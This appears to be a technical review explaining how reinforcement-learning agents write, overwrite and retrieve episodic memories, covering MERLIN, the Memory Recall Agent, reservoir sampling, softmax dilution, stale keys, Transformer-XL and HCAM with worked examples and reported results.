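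But a record written at a boundary contains only what the LSTM still retains. Suppose the corridor had a doorway every 100 steps and the agent wrote only at doorways. By step 510 it would have filled five slots instead of 510, but the record from step 100 would include the panel's colour only if the LSTM had retained it for 90 steps. If the only boundary were the end of the episode, the agent would have no records to read at the doors.

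Extra records take up space and also compete with the useful ones when the agent reads from memory. Lu, Hasson and colleagues (2022), in *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, trained an LSTM with an external memory to predict what comes next in artificial events of 16 steps. Each step reveals one randomly chosen feature of the situation, so the LSTM has received more information by the end of an event than by the middle. The network stored its cell state at the end of each event and could use it later, when a second event followed from the same situation. When Lu and colleagues made it store another record halfway through, its predictions got worse.

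The halfway record contained fewer features than the final one but often won the competition for retrieval. The LSTM's state strongly reflects how far the network is into an event. Early in the second event, when a memory would help most, the current state therefore resembled the halfway record more than the final one. Halfway records of different events were also easier to confuse than final records. The result held when the network had trained with both records, so unfamiliarity does not explain it.

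These events favour waiting until the end to write, since knowledge only accumulates as an event unfolds. In a task where the LSTM forgets things along the way, an earlier record might be the only good one. Lu and colleagues also set the writing times by hand, whereas some agents learn when to store.

A fixed schedule can miss things altogether. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, point out that a robot storing at regular intervals accumulates thousands of records of nothing new, while a brief but important event may fall between two of them. Their robot memory stores eight frames whenever the video becomes surprising. A pretrained network turns the latest 64 frames into a vector $f_t$ of $D = 1{,}024$ numbers, and the surprise is its average distance from recent values:

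$$s(t) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{|f_t[d] - \mu_t[d]|}{\sigma_t[d]}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over a window of 64 past vectors. The system writes a record at each peak of $s(t)$ above a threshold, which came to 1.28 records a minute and 1.7% of all frames. A language model then used the memory to answer questions about what the robot had seen. It got 79.6% right, compared with 76.1% when the same number of records came from regular intervals or from random moments, and 71.1% with no such records at all. When the questions were about time, records from regular intervals made the average error larger than having none, 1.94 minutes against 1.79, while surprising moments reduced it to 1.51. Gorlo and colleagues did not train the robot by reinforcement learning, and the gain over regular intervals is modest, but it came without using any more storage.

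### First in, first out, or least used

The Memory Recall Agent has 2,048 slots for tasks built in the Unity game engine and 1,024 for the others. When the slots are full, each new record overwrites the oldest, a rule called first in, first out. Every record therefore lasts the same number of steps, whatever it contains. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, calls the rule "importance-blind".

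1,024 slots would cover about 68 seconds at MERLIN's 15 steps a second. One of the Memory Recall Agent's tasks is to say whether two images differ, and the hardest version shows them up to 250 seconds apart. If the agent ran at a similar speed, the record of the first image would be overwritten long before the second appeared. The agent scored 43.0 on that version with its slots and 42.7 without them, so the LSTM could evidently retain the image over the delay by itself.

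MERLIN overwrites the row it has used least. Each row $k$ has a usage counter, which starts at 0 and, once the row has been written, goes up by the weight the row receives in every read:

$$u_{t+1}[k] = u_t[k] + \sum_i w^i_{t+1}[k]$$

The sum is over the agent's queries, and the next record goes into the row with the smallest $u$. The counter matters only when an episode produces more records than the matrix has rows, as in the water mazes. Wayne and colleagues do not compare this rule with any other.

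A four-slot memory shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the agent passes a panel, a lamp, an apple and a doorway in its first four steps, then a wall and a window. At each step it reads once before it writes, and each read puts all its weight on one slot. It reads the panel's record at steps 2 and 3.

| Step | Record read | New record | Slots under first in, first out | Slots under least used, with counts |
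|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | lamp | doorway | panel, lamp, apple, doorway | panel 2, lamp 1, apple 0, doorway 0 |
| 5 | doorway | wall | wall, lamp, apple, doorway | panel 2, lamp 1, wall 0, doorway 1 |
| 6 | lamp | window | wall, window, apple, doorway | panel 2, lamp 2, window 0, doorway 1 |

At step 5, first in, first out overwrites the panel and keeps the apple, so an agent that needs the panel at step 7 can no longer retrieve it. The least-used rule keeps the panel and overwrites the apple, because the agent had not yet retrieved the apple. The record of the panel in the long corridor is at the same risk under the least-used rule, since the agent has no use for it until the doors appear.

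The least-used rule also deleted the wall after a single step. A new record has had little time to be read, so it can easily be the next one overwritten, and a series of new records may replace one another in a single slot while old ones remain. In MERLIN, this risk depends on whether a row's counter returns to zero when the row is overwritten, which Wayne and colleagues do not specify. New records should get some protection because MERLIN's reads spread some weight over every row and one of its queries usually concentrates on places close to the agent.

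Neural Episodic Control overwrites the slot that was read least recently rather than least often, so a record that was read often long ago can eventually be replaced. This does not guarantee an improvement either. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) compares replacement rules for software agents with limited memory, on a scale where first in, first out scores 0 and a perfect rule that knows the future scores 1. On two tasks, keeping a running sum and keeping a running list of the largest items, overwriting the least recently used record scored between −0.23 and 0.05. Past use did not predict future need on these tasks. Once its slots are full, *ELMUR* (2025) blends new content into the slot it updated longest ago instead of deleting the old record outright.

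### Keeping a weighted random sample

None of these rules depends on what a record contains. In *Integrating Episodic Memory into a Reinforcement Learning Agent Using Reservoir Sampling*, Young, Sutton and Yang (2018) describe an agent that stores raw observations, which they call states. They trained a write network that gives each state $S_i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 when it arrives. The memory is a random sample of past states, in which states with higher weights are more likely to appear. With $n$ slots, the probability that the memory holds a particular set of $n$ past states is proportional to the product of their weights.

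If a memory has two slots and three past states have weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, multiplying the weights in each possible pair gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The memory therefore holds the first and second states with a probability of 57%, the first and third with 29%, and the second and third with 14%.

Drawing such a sample seems to require keeping every past state. Reservoir sampling avoids this by updating the sample as each new item arrives. With one slot, the new state replaces the old one with probability

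$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{W + w_{\text{new}}}$$

where $W$ is the sum of all earlier weights. A past state $i$ was in the slot with probability $w_i/W$ and survives with probability $W/(W + w_{\text{new}})$. Multiplying the two gives $w_i/(W + w_{\text{new}})$, which is exactly what it should be now that there is one more state to choose from.

With several slots, the agent puts the new state in a buffer and goes through the slots in order. At each one it may swap the buffer's state with the slot's, with probability

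$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that this slot should have held its present state before the new state arrived, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that it should hold it now, each given the contents of the earlier slots. The algorithm discards whatever is left in the buffer after processing the last slot. Young and colleagues compute these probabilities from two short lists of running totals, so the computation per step grows with the number of slots but not with the length of the history.

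The weights come from experience. To act, the agent draws one state from memory, with states that match its query more likely to be drawn, and gives it to the policy along with the current observation. It then computes

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

where $V$ is its estimate of future reward, so $\delta_t$ is positive when things turn out better than expected. The estimated gradient for the weight of the state it drew is $\delta_t / w_i$, and for every other state it is zero. If recalling a state was followed by a pleasant surprise, the write network learns to give similar states a higher weight. Since the whole observation is still in the slot, the agent can run the write network on it again, and no gradient has to travel back through the steps in between.

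This relies on some approximations. Updating only the state the agent drew from memory is reasonable if the agent already tends to recall useful states, which is not true early in training. The derivation also treats the agent's history as independent of the contents of its memory, although those contents affect its actions and so what it sees next.

Young and colleagues tested the method on a task they call the secret informant problem. The agent moves along a chain of ten states and then chooses one of three actions. One state on the way, the informant, shows the right action, while the others show random ones. A harder version has two decisions, each with its own informant, and rewards the agent only if it gets both right. The agent came close to perfect scores after about 25,000 episodes with one decision, 50,000 with two, and 80,000 with two decisions and a chain of twenty states. In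 each case the weights of the useless states fell nearly to zero, while those of the informants stayed much higher.

Two of the nine bits in each observation mark whether the state is an informant, so the write network had to learn to read a label. This is far simpler than recognising from an image that a panel will matter later. The memories also had only one or three slots, and the longest chain had twenty states.

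Longer episodes would be harder even with a good write network, because small weights add up. If the network gave the corridor's panel a weight of 0.9 and each of 500 other views a weight of 0.01, the other views would have a combined weight of 5. When the agent reached the doors, a one-slot memory would still contain the panel only 15% of the time, and a ten-slot memory 65% of the time. A ten-slot first-in, first-out memory would certainly have lost it.

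## How queries find the right slot

An agent can't use a record it can't find, even if the record hasn't been overwritten. Agents differ in what they put in the query, how they score it against the keys and how many slots they read.

### The read in two agents

The Memory Recall Agent of Faulkner and colleagues forms its query just before its LSTM updates:

$$q_t = W_q[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_q$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current image, $h_{t-1}$ is the LSTM state from the previous step, and $W_q$ and $b_q$ are learned. The query has 128 numbers, like the keys. The agent finds the ten slots whose keys lie nearest to it by L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, and computes

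$$m_t = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \propto \frac{1}{\epsilon + \lVert q_t - (W_k[p_j, v_j] + b_k)\rVert^2}$$

The expression in round brackets is the key of slot $j$. The agent recomputes it from the slot's image embedding $p_j$ and LSTM state $v_j$, using its current key weights. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This is the inverse-distance kernel of Neural Episodic Control, although Faulkner and colleagues call the read a form of dot-product attention. The read-out $m_t$ enters the LSTM together with $x_t$, so it can affect the action at the same step.

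In MERLIN, two networks read from the same table. The predictor, which also writes to it, sends out three queries at each step, and the policy sends out one. Wayne and colleagues use the same matching as in RL-MEM. The score of row $j$ is its cosine similarity to the query $q$,

$$c_j = \frac{q \cdot M[j]}{|q|\,|M[j]|}$$

and the same exponential formula as before, known as the softmax function, turns the scores into weights. Each query has its own sharpness, $\beta = \log(1 + e^{s})$, where the network outputs $s$. This keeps $\beta$ above zero, so a better match always gets more weight. The predictor's read-outs go into its LSTM at the next step, while the policy uses its own read-out at once to choose the action. Having several queries lets MERLIN look for different things at the same time, such as the goal and a doorway on the way to it.

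### Cosine, dot product and distance

The choice of score can change which slot wins. Take the query $(1, 0)$ and three keys:

| Key | Cosine | Dot product | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (3, 0) | 1.00 | 3 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 0.71 | 5 | 41 |

The first key is nearest to the query, the second has the highest cosine because it points in the same direction as the query, and the third has the largest dot product because it is long. If all the vectors had length 1, the three scores would rank the keys in the same order.

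Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so MERLIN needs a separate $\beta$ to control how sharp a read is. With a dot product, the network can sharpen the read by making the query vector longer. Multiplying the query by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten.

### Sharpness and dilution

Suppose a memory has three slots, with cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 to the query. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, so the read-out is a blend of all three. At $\beta = 10$ the weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.001.

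Now suppose that one slot matches at 0.9 and 999 others match at 0.1. The best match gets a weight of about 0.75 at $\beta = 10$, but only 0.002 at $\beta = 1$, where the many poor matches together get nearly all the weight. This effect is called dilution. If the best match is the record of the corridor's panel, changing the panel's colour from red to green would shift the read-out at $\beta = 1$ by only 0.2% of the difference between the red and green records.

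Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is inevitable when the scores stay within fixed limits. In MERLIN's notation, their bound for any one of $n$ slots is

$$w_j \le \frac{1}{n}\, e^{\beta\,(c_{\max} - c_{\min})}$$

With $\beta = 10$ and cosines between 0.1 and 0.9, one slot's weight can be at most $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ times another's, so no slot in a memory of 100,000 can get more than 3% of the total weight. Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but the weight spread across more items as the researchers kept doubling the size of the set.

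This dilution is less serious for an agent than it may seem, because the sharpness the agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots. To keep the match's weight at 0.75 in the example, $\beta$ has to rise from 10 with 1,000 slots to 12.9 with 10,000 and 15.8 with 100,000. MERLIN computes a new $\beta$ for each read, so it could learn to make this adjustment. The risk is greatest when the memory is much larger in use than it was in training, because the network has never had to produce such a high $\beta$. Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting the sharpness after training, which they call an ad hoc fix. Always taking the best match would avoid dilution, but they warn that this can make an already trained network less accurate, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

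The other solution is to read only a few slots. If the agent in the example kept only the ten best matches, the right slot's weight at $\beta = 1$ would rise from 0.002 to 0.20. The Memory Recall Agent needs such a limit even more, because the inverse-distance kernel gives distant slots much more weight. Suppose the right key is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the query and the other 999 are at 2. The right slot would get 2% of the weight if the agent read all 1,000 slots, but 69% if it read only the ten nearest.

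Limiting retrieval to the ten nearest slots has a drawback, since a slot just outside the ten contributes nothing. An agent that writes at every step also fills its memory with near-duplicates, so all ten neighbours may come from the same second of experience. This does no harm if the agent needs only that second, but it leaves no room for any other event the agent may need.

### Keys that go out of date

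The Memory Recall Agent searches using its saved keys, which is much faster than recomputing them all. A saved key is stale if it no longer matches the key that the current weights would produce.

Suppose keys and queries are single numbers, each an image feature multiplied by the same weight. While the weight is 1, the agent records a view with feature 2, so the saved key is 2. Training then raises the weight to 2, and the agent records a different view with feature 2.5, whose key is 5. If the agent returns to the first view, its query is 4. That is 2 away from the first view's saved key but only 1 away from the second's, so a nearest-key lookup would pick the wrong record. Recomputing the first key with the current weight would give 4, an exact match.

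This is why the agent recomputes the keys of the ten nearest slots before weighting them. This only partly fixes the problem, because the search still uses the saved keys, so a stale key can keep the right slot out of the ten. The agent also does not recompute the slot's image embedding and LSTM state, which come from an older version of the network. Faulkner and colleagues saw no harm from staleness in their experiments, probably because the agent empties its memory after every episode, before the keys can get very old. Staleness is a greater risk in a store that is kept across episodes, which is one reason Neural Episodic Control changes its keys slowly. Keys written after training stops do not go stale in either kind of store.

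### What the query is made from

Two years before MERLIN, *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of forming a query. Its memory Q-networks are versions of DQN that store only the most recent frames. Each slot has a key and separate content, both linear functions of the encoded frame. The agents take the dot product of the query with each key and turn the results into weights with a softmax.

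The plain memory Q-network (MQN) forms its query from the current frame alone. The recurrent version (RMQN) uses an LSTM's state, which also reflects earlier frames. The feedback version (FRMQN) also gives the LSTM the previous memory read-out, so each retrieval can influence the next query.

The first test, the I-Maze, resembles the corridor task. A yellow or green block near the start indicates whether the agent should go to the red or the blue block at the far end. Oh and colleagues trained the agents with 11 slots on corridors of 5, 7 and 9 blocks, then tested them with 49 slots on corridors of up to 40 blocks. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent reached the correct block. DRQN is a DQN with an LSTM but no slots.

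| Agent | 9 blocks | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 99.0 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 46.6 |
| DRQN | 98.4 | 63.6 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| MQN | 98.0 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 77.2 |
| RMQN | 94.6 | 96.3 | 87.1 | 71.3 |
| FRMQN | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 89.0 |

DQN predictably fails in long corridors because it receives only the last 12 frames, which no longer include the indicator. DRQN is a fairer comparison because it received up to 50 frames in these tests, but its LSTM had learned to retain the indicator's colour only over short corridors.

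MQN does well here because the current frame is enough to form a useful query, since the agent always needs the indicator when it sees the coloured blocks at the end. FRMQN put its weight sharply on the indicator's frame only when it reached the end of the corridor. The other two memory agents spread their weight more widely, which Oh and colleagues link to the agents' more frequent mistakes in long corridors. Dilution would produce this pattern when a memory grows from 11 slots to 49. In 40-block corridors, the indicator may also have dropped out of the 49 slots in some episodes, because the agent spends steps on turning as well as walking.

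In randomly generated mazes, MQN, which bases its query on the current frame, was less successful than the two agents with an LSTM. In mazes with an indicator and one goal that were larger than the training mazes, MQN succeeded in 55.5% of episodes and each LSTM agent in 63.4%. The LSTM also feeds directly into the choice of action, so better queries may explain only part of the difference.

A third task exposed a limit of the read-out. The agent looks into two rooms with coloured patterns and must go to the blue block if the patterns are the same and the red block if they differ. MQN was right 99.0% of the time on the training maps but only 69.3% on new ones. It retrieved both patterns but blended them into one vector, which can hide whether they differ. If each room had two tiles, blending a black-and-white room equally with its mirror image would give two mid-grey tiles, the same result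 as blending two identical grey rooms. Oh and colleagues think MQN memorised the blends from its training maps. FRMQN scored 91.8% on the new maps, apparently because it shifted its retrieval weight from one room to the other over several steps and compared them in its LSTM.

### Finding a context and restoring an old state

The episodic LSTM of *Been There, Done That* uses a simpler search with a more unusual ending. It looks up only the slot whose context is nearest to the current one by cosine distance, and adds the cell state stored there directly to its current one:

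$$c_t = i_t \circ c_{\text{in}} + f_t \circ c_{t-1} + r_t \circ c_{\text{ep}}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The first two terms are the ordinary LSTM update, with its gates $i_t$ for new input and $f_t$ for the previous state. The third term is the retrieved state $c_{\text{ep}}$, multiplied by a reinstatement gate:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_{xr}x_t + W_{hr}h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

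The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of the gate between 0 and 1. Because the old and new states come from the same LSTM, the number at each position plays roughly the same role in both, and the rest of the network can use the restored state without learning to convert it.

In the first of five experiments, the agent had ten pulls to find the best of ten slot-machine arms. One arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%, so an agent that knew the good arm would earn nine rewards on average, while one that chose at random would earn 1.8. Each problem had a ten-digit binary "barcode" and came up ten times. The designers regularly emptied the memory store and reshuffled which barcode went with which arm, so the network could not memorize the answers in its weights. The episodic LSTM earned far more than an ordinary LSTM, even one that received the barcode as input.

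The second experiment replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters and showed a new drawing of a character each time it appeared. With its weights frozen, the agent made fewer poor choices each time a character returned. At first it did about as well as standard algorithms for such problems. After a few exposures it did better, because those algorithms start from scratch each time. The embeddings came from a network already trained on such characters, so the agent did not have to learn which drawings showed the same character.

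A retrieved state can also contain information the agent does not need. In the third experiment, each of two arms had its own character, and the arms appeared in new pairs and positions. The retrieved state therefore usually included information about an arm that was no longer there, but the agent still improved with experience. In the fourth experiment, the agent searched a grid of 16 squares for a hidden goal. On its second visit to a maze, it took a shortest path to the goal in all the sample runs shown.

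The fifth experiment used a two-step choice in which each action usually, but not always, led to a particular second state. When a barcode from an earlier episode reappeared, reaching the same state as in that episode guaranteed the same reward. The agent learned to combine the remembered outcome with its knowledge of which action usually led where. The gate opened wider when a familiar barcode appeared, but its average value was nearly the same whether the agent then chose correctly (0.365) or wrongly (0.358), so we can learn little from this difference about how the gate helps.

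In all five experiments, the designers also tried feeding the retrieved state to the LSTM as an ordinary input, and performance fell to chance. They think the 50 extra, noisy numbers obscured the previous action and reward. This doesn't always happen, since the Memory Recall Agent takes in a far larger read-out as an ordinary input and learns many tasks with it. Restoring the state directly makes learning easier in small tasks like these, where only a few inputs matter.

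The agent received the context as a separate input, ready to use as a key. Most agents have to work out from their observations what to search by, a harder problem that was left for later work.

### When similarity misleads

Two different moments can look almost the same. If the right record has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the query and a look-alike has 0.88, their weights at $\beta = 10$ are 0.55 and 0.45. Raising $\beta$ to 100 makes the weights 0.88 and 0.12, but if a little noise swaps the two scores, the wrong record gets the 0.88. The remedy is to add information to the key that distinguishes the moments. The Memory Recall Agent's keys include the LSTM state, so two identical views can have different keys if different events came before them and the LSTM state still reflects that difference.

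The opposite problem arises when the useful record does not resemble what the agent currently sees. At the end of the corridor, the agent sees two doors, and a search by appearance would mostly return other views of doors and walls. It has to learn to retrieve the record of a panel when it sees doors. Faulkner and colleagues expected their slots to help most in two tasks that an agent can solve by matching single images exactly, and that is what they found.

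Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) tested this problem in *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*. Their agent searches a grid of 16 squares for a hidden platform. It sees the squares around it and receives a context vector that identifies the maze. In half of the episodes, it explores a new maze for five trials, while in the others, each trial takes place in one of the last five mazes. At the end of a trial, the agent stores the state of its recurrent network as content, and it reads from memory using a dot product and softmax.

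In the first experiment, queries and keys were the raw input. The agent took fewer unnecessary steps when it returned to a maze if the context vector was the same as before, but not if it had changed. In the second experiment, the agent received the context $W e$ while exploring a maze and $e$ when it returned, with the same matrix $W$ for every maze. Zheng and colleagues added small networks to compute the query and the key, and trained them along with the rest of the agent. These learned queries and keys clearly outperformed both raw-input matching and random retrieval.

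Raw matching was very unlikely to win, because $W$ was included to hide the resemblance. It is more informative that the agent learned the hidden relation at all. However, learning a single fixed linear relation in a tiny maze is much simpler than learning to associate doors with a panel.

A third experiment gave each maze two possible goals, with a different matrix for each, and told the agent which goal was current. When exploration trials for the two goals alternated, the agent learned to match queries with keys for only one goal. When the trials for each goal were grouped into separate blocks, it learned both, and its queries and keys came to strongly reflect the current goal. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the blocks gave the recurrent network a cleaner state to store. If so, the failure with alternating goals came partly from what was stored rather than from the search.

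Always reading from memory also had a drawback for their agent. In a new maze no record is relevant, but the softmax weights still add up to 1, so the read returns something anyway. Agents without a memory explored new mazes better than this agent, which had learned to rely on its records.

### The same division in the brain

An agent whose key is the whole row, like MERLIN, has to use one vector both to find a record and to store its content. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that these purposes conflict, because a good key makes a record easy to tell apart from others, while good stored content preserves what happened. In a small simulation, they trained pairs of two-number keys and contents to return the right answer for each of two classes. The keys of the two classes moved to opposite corners of the plane, and the contents moved to the right answers.

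Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also separates keys from contents, storing keys in the hippocampus and contents in the neocortex. One piece of evidence is that as people learn to distinguish two overlapping routes, their hippocampal activity for the shared stretch becomes less similar between the routes. People can also often tell that they know an answer before they can recall it, as if a query had matched a key without retrieving the content. Gershman and colleagues call these links speculative. *Perspective* (2026), a review of memory hardware, repeats the proposal but adds that the brain, unlike MERLIN, probably does not search all its memories at once.

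Gershman and colleagues also argue that people forget mainly because retrieval fails, and that the memories themselves survive. To illustrate this, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to 9%. A layer trained this way is mathematically equivalent to a store with one slot for every training step, so they could strengthen the keys from the digit training without retraining the network. It could then classify digits again. Guessing between the two digits would have given 50% accuracy, so at 9% the network was probably labelling digits as clothes, and the stronger keys made it favour the digit labels again.

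The argument applies only partly to agents with a fixed number of slots, because they lose a record when they overwrite it. Until then, a wrong choice at the corridor's doors may mean only that the query failed to find the record.

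## Recalling whole events and combining several memories

Sometimes an agent's memory search works but the agent still can't answer, because no single moment contains the answer. *Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task like this, called the ballet. The agent stands in the middle of a room while two, four or eight dancers, each with its own colour and shape, perform one after another. Each solo lasts 16 steps, with a pause of 16 or 48 steps before the next. The agent then receives the name of a dance and earns a reward if it goes to the dancer who performed it.

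In the clockwise circle, the dancer moves up, right, down, down, left, left and so on around its starting square. In the anticlockwise circle, it moves up, left, down, down, right, right and so on. Both dances pass through the same nine squares, so a record of any one moment could come from either dance. Averaging all 16 records hardly helps, because the two dances have nearly identical averages. An agent with single-moment slots could still succeed if its LSTM recognised each dance as it happened and a slot stored the result. But the LSTM would have to do this for every dance, before the agent knew which one mattered.

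### Transformers as agent memory

A transformer can combine separate moments after they have happened. It turns each time step into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every step uses a query to read from the earlier steps with a dot product and softmax, then adds the result to its own vector. Later layers can compare and combine several moments because the vectors they read already contain the results of earlier reads. The past inputs the transformer can read are its context, which works like a within-episode store with a slot for every step.

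Transformers were hard to train by reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) tested Transformer-XL, which stores vectors from earlier steps at every layer and reads them without sending gradients back into them. Their model had 12 layers that each remembered 512 steps, so information could in principle reach the agent from 6,144 steps back. They trained it on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100. After 10 billion steps it scored 5.0, while an LSTM agent scored 99.3.

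Two changes solved the problem. Moving a normalisation step to the input of each sub-layer raised the score to 107.0. Adding gates raised it to 117.6. Each gate mixes, number by number, a sub-layer's input $x$ with a new vector $\hat h$, which it computes from that input and the sub-layer's output:

$$g = (1-z) \circ x + z \circ \hat{h}$$

Parisotto and colleagues set a bias so that $z$ starts at roughly 0.12, which lets most of the input through unchanged. The untrained agent therefore acts almost entirely on its current view. They argue that an agent has to learn simple reactions before its memory is useful.

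This gated Transformer-XL scored slightly above MERLIN's 115.2, even though MERLIN had trained for ten times as many steps. However, the training algorithms differed, and MERLIN scores slightly higher, 89.4 to 89.1, when each level's score is capped at 100. The transformer also had 66 million parameters, compared with the LSTM's 9 million. A thinner version with 22 million still scored 111.5.

### Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory

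The Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory, or HCAM, makes each record a stretch of consecutive steps. Lampinen and colleagues cut the past into chunks of a fixed length $C$. The stored content of chunk $i$ is the whole sequence of vectors $M_i$, and its key $S_i$ is their average. A read has two stages. The agent first compares its query with the keys of all $N$ chunks:

$$R = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(x) \cdot S\big)$$

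Here $x$ is the normalised vector for the current step and $Q$ is a learned linear layer. The agent then takes the $k$ chunks with the highest relevance $R_i$, reads the individual steps within each, and adds up the results:

$$m = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} R_i \,\mathrm{MHA}(x, M_i)$$

MHA stands for multi-head attention, which runs several ordinary transformer reads in parallel. If three chunks have relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $k = 2$, the agent ignores the third chunk, reads the first two in detail, and weights their results by 0.6 and 0.3.

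Averaging discards most of the order within a chunk, so raw views of the two circle dances would produce almost the same key. But the key only has to lead the agent to the right part of the episode, where it can then read the steps in detail. The agent also has four layers, each with its own chunks. The upper layers store vectors that the lower layers have already combined with those of neighbouring steps, so even an average can carry some information about order.

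One read takes $O(N + kC)$ comparisons, against $O(NC)$ for a transformer that reads every step. For an episode of 10,240 steps split into 320 chunks of 32, with $k = 8$, HCAM makes 320 + 256 = 576 comparisons instead of 10,240. The saving is small in short episodes. In practice, Lampinen and colleagues' agent ran about 30–40% faster than the gated Transformer-XL, partly because it had no gates. HCAM saves no storage, since every step stays in memory in case its chunk is needed.

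### Dances, hidden objects and new words

Lampinen and colleagues compared HCAM with the gated Transformer-XL and an LSTM, training each three times. The table gives the percentage of correct final choices and the standard deviation across runs.

| Test | Chance | HCAM | Gated Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dances, 16-step pauses | 12.5 | 98.1 ± 3.3 | 65.7 ± 13.7 | 25.2 ± 2.7 |
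| 8 dances, 48-step pauses | 12.5 | 97.2 ± 2.5 | 49.2 ± 13.0 | 29.7 ± 9.4 |
| Hidden objects, no delays | 33 | 96.7 ± 0.9 | 82.2 ± 28.7 | 33.2 ± 6.6 |
| Hidden objects, 30-second delays | 33 | 91.7 ± 8.3 | 46.1 ± 20.0 | 34.8 ± 5.5 |
| New words, 10 distractor tasks | 33 | 93.0 ± 4.0 | 76.7 ± 12.5 | 21.0 ± 18.3 |
| New words, first of 4 episodes | 33 | 82.8 ± 6.4 | 49.3 ± 16.5 | 19.8 ± 17.4 |

With two dances and short pauses, all three agents scored above 96%. With eight dances, the transformer's score fell to 65.7%. Each of its layers kept 256 earlier steps, enough to cover the 240-step performance, so it must have failed to find the records or to combine them. HCAM read up to eight chunks of 32 steps, which together cover nearly the whole performance, so its advantage on this version can't come from leaving out irrelevant steps. It more likely comes from grouping the steps.

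The object-permanence task is set in a 3D room with three identical boxes. An object jumps out of each box in turn and drops back in, with up to 30 seconds between objects. The lids then close, the agent has to turn away, and it is told which object to find. HCAM learned the version with 30-second delays even without training on shorter ones, reaching 82.9%, while the transformer stayed at chance.

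In the rapid word-learning task, the agent hears the names of three unfamiliar objects once each and must later lift the one it hears named. Between these two stages, Lampinen and colleagues inserted distractor tasks in which the agent lifts familiar objects. They trained agents with zero, one or two distractors and tested them with ten. HCAM and the transformer mastered the training tasks, but HCAM kept more of its accuracy in the longer test. The LSTM fell below chance because it often ran out of time, which counted as a failure.

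In the last test, the agent kept its memory from one episode to the next, which it never did in training. It went through four episodes, each with its own new words, and at the end of the fourth had to find an object it had learned to name in the first. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as recall four episodes later, though the agent learned only three more sets of words in between. HCAM was right 82.8% of the time. In a related analysis, all four of its layers gave more weight to the first learning phase when the question was about a word from that phase.

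A configuration error had given HCAM a longer local window than intended in the ballet and word tasks. Correcting it barely changed performance on the ballet task but weakened HCAM on the longer word tests. Lampinen and colleagues put easier tests in the main results and moved the original ones, including one with 20 distractors, to an appendix. On the original tests, the corrected agent beat chance in two cases out of three. The figures in the table come from the corrected agent, but the analysis of its weights and most of the additional experiments used the longer window.

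### What HCAM depends on

Reading fewer steps did not by itself improve the transformer. When Lampinen and colleagues limited it to its 16 most relevant single steps, it did no better on the ballet and failed to learn the word task. Doubling the transformer's width or depth did not let it match HCAM on the word task. HCAM could learn the shorter tasks by recalling one chunk ($k = 1$), but it needed at least four with 30-second delays between objects. That comparison used only one run per setting.

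HCAM also depends on an auxiliary loss that trains it to reconstruct its inputs. Without this loss, it stayed near chance on the ballet task and below chance on the word task.

The chunk boundaries fall at fixed intervals, whatever is happening. In the ballet task, the usual chunk of 32 steps covers exactly one solo and one short pause, but the agent did not depend on that match, since it also did well with chunks of 12 steps. Lampinen and colleagues still expect that better boundaries and a learned summary would help. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) describes one way to learn boundaries for sequences of actions, using a network that tends to start a new chunk where consecutive vectors differ. *HLA-WM* (2026) describes a video-generation model that keeps fixed chunks but uses the camera's position to choose which earlier chunks to retrieve.

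### Planning a route from separate memories

Choosing a route from separate memories requires linking them through the places they share. Suppose an agent has walked from A to B on one occasion and from B to C on another, and now has to get from A to C. Neither memory contains the whole route, and a weighted sum of the two may lose the fact that the first ends where the second begins.

The Episodic Planning Network of Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, replaces the weighted sum with repeated exchanges between slots. Each slot holds one transition: the previous observation, the action and the observation that followed. The agent attaches the current goal to every slot and then lets each slot read from all the others. Writing $B_i$ for the whole set of slots after $i$ passes, the update is

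$$B_{i+1} = f\big(B_i + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(B_i))\big)$$

Every pass uses the same weights, including those of the small network $f$. LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard range. After the last pass, the agent attaches its current observation to each slot, runs each result through another small network, and takes the largest value in each position across the slots to get a single vector for the policy.

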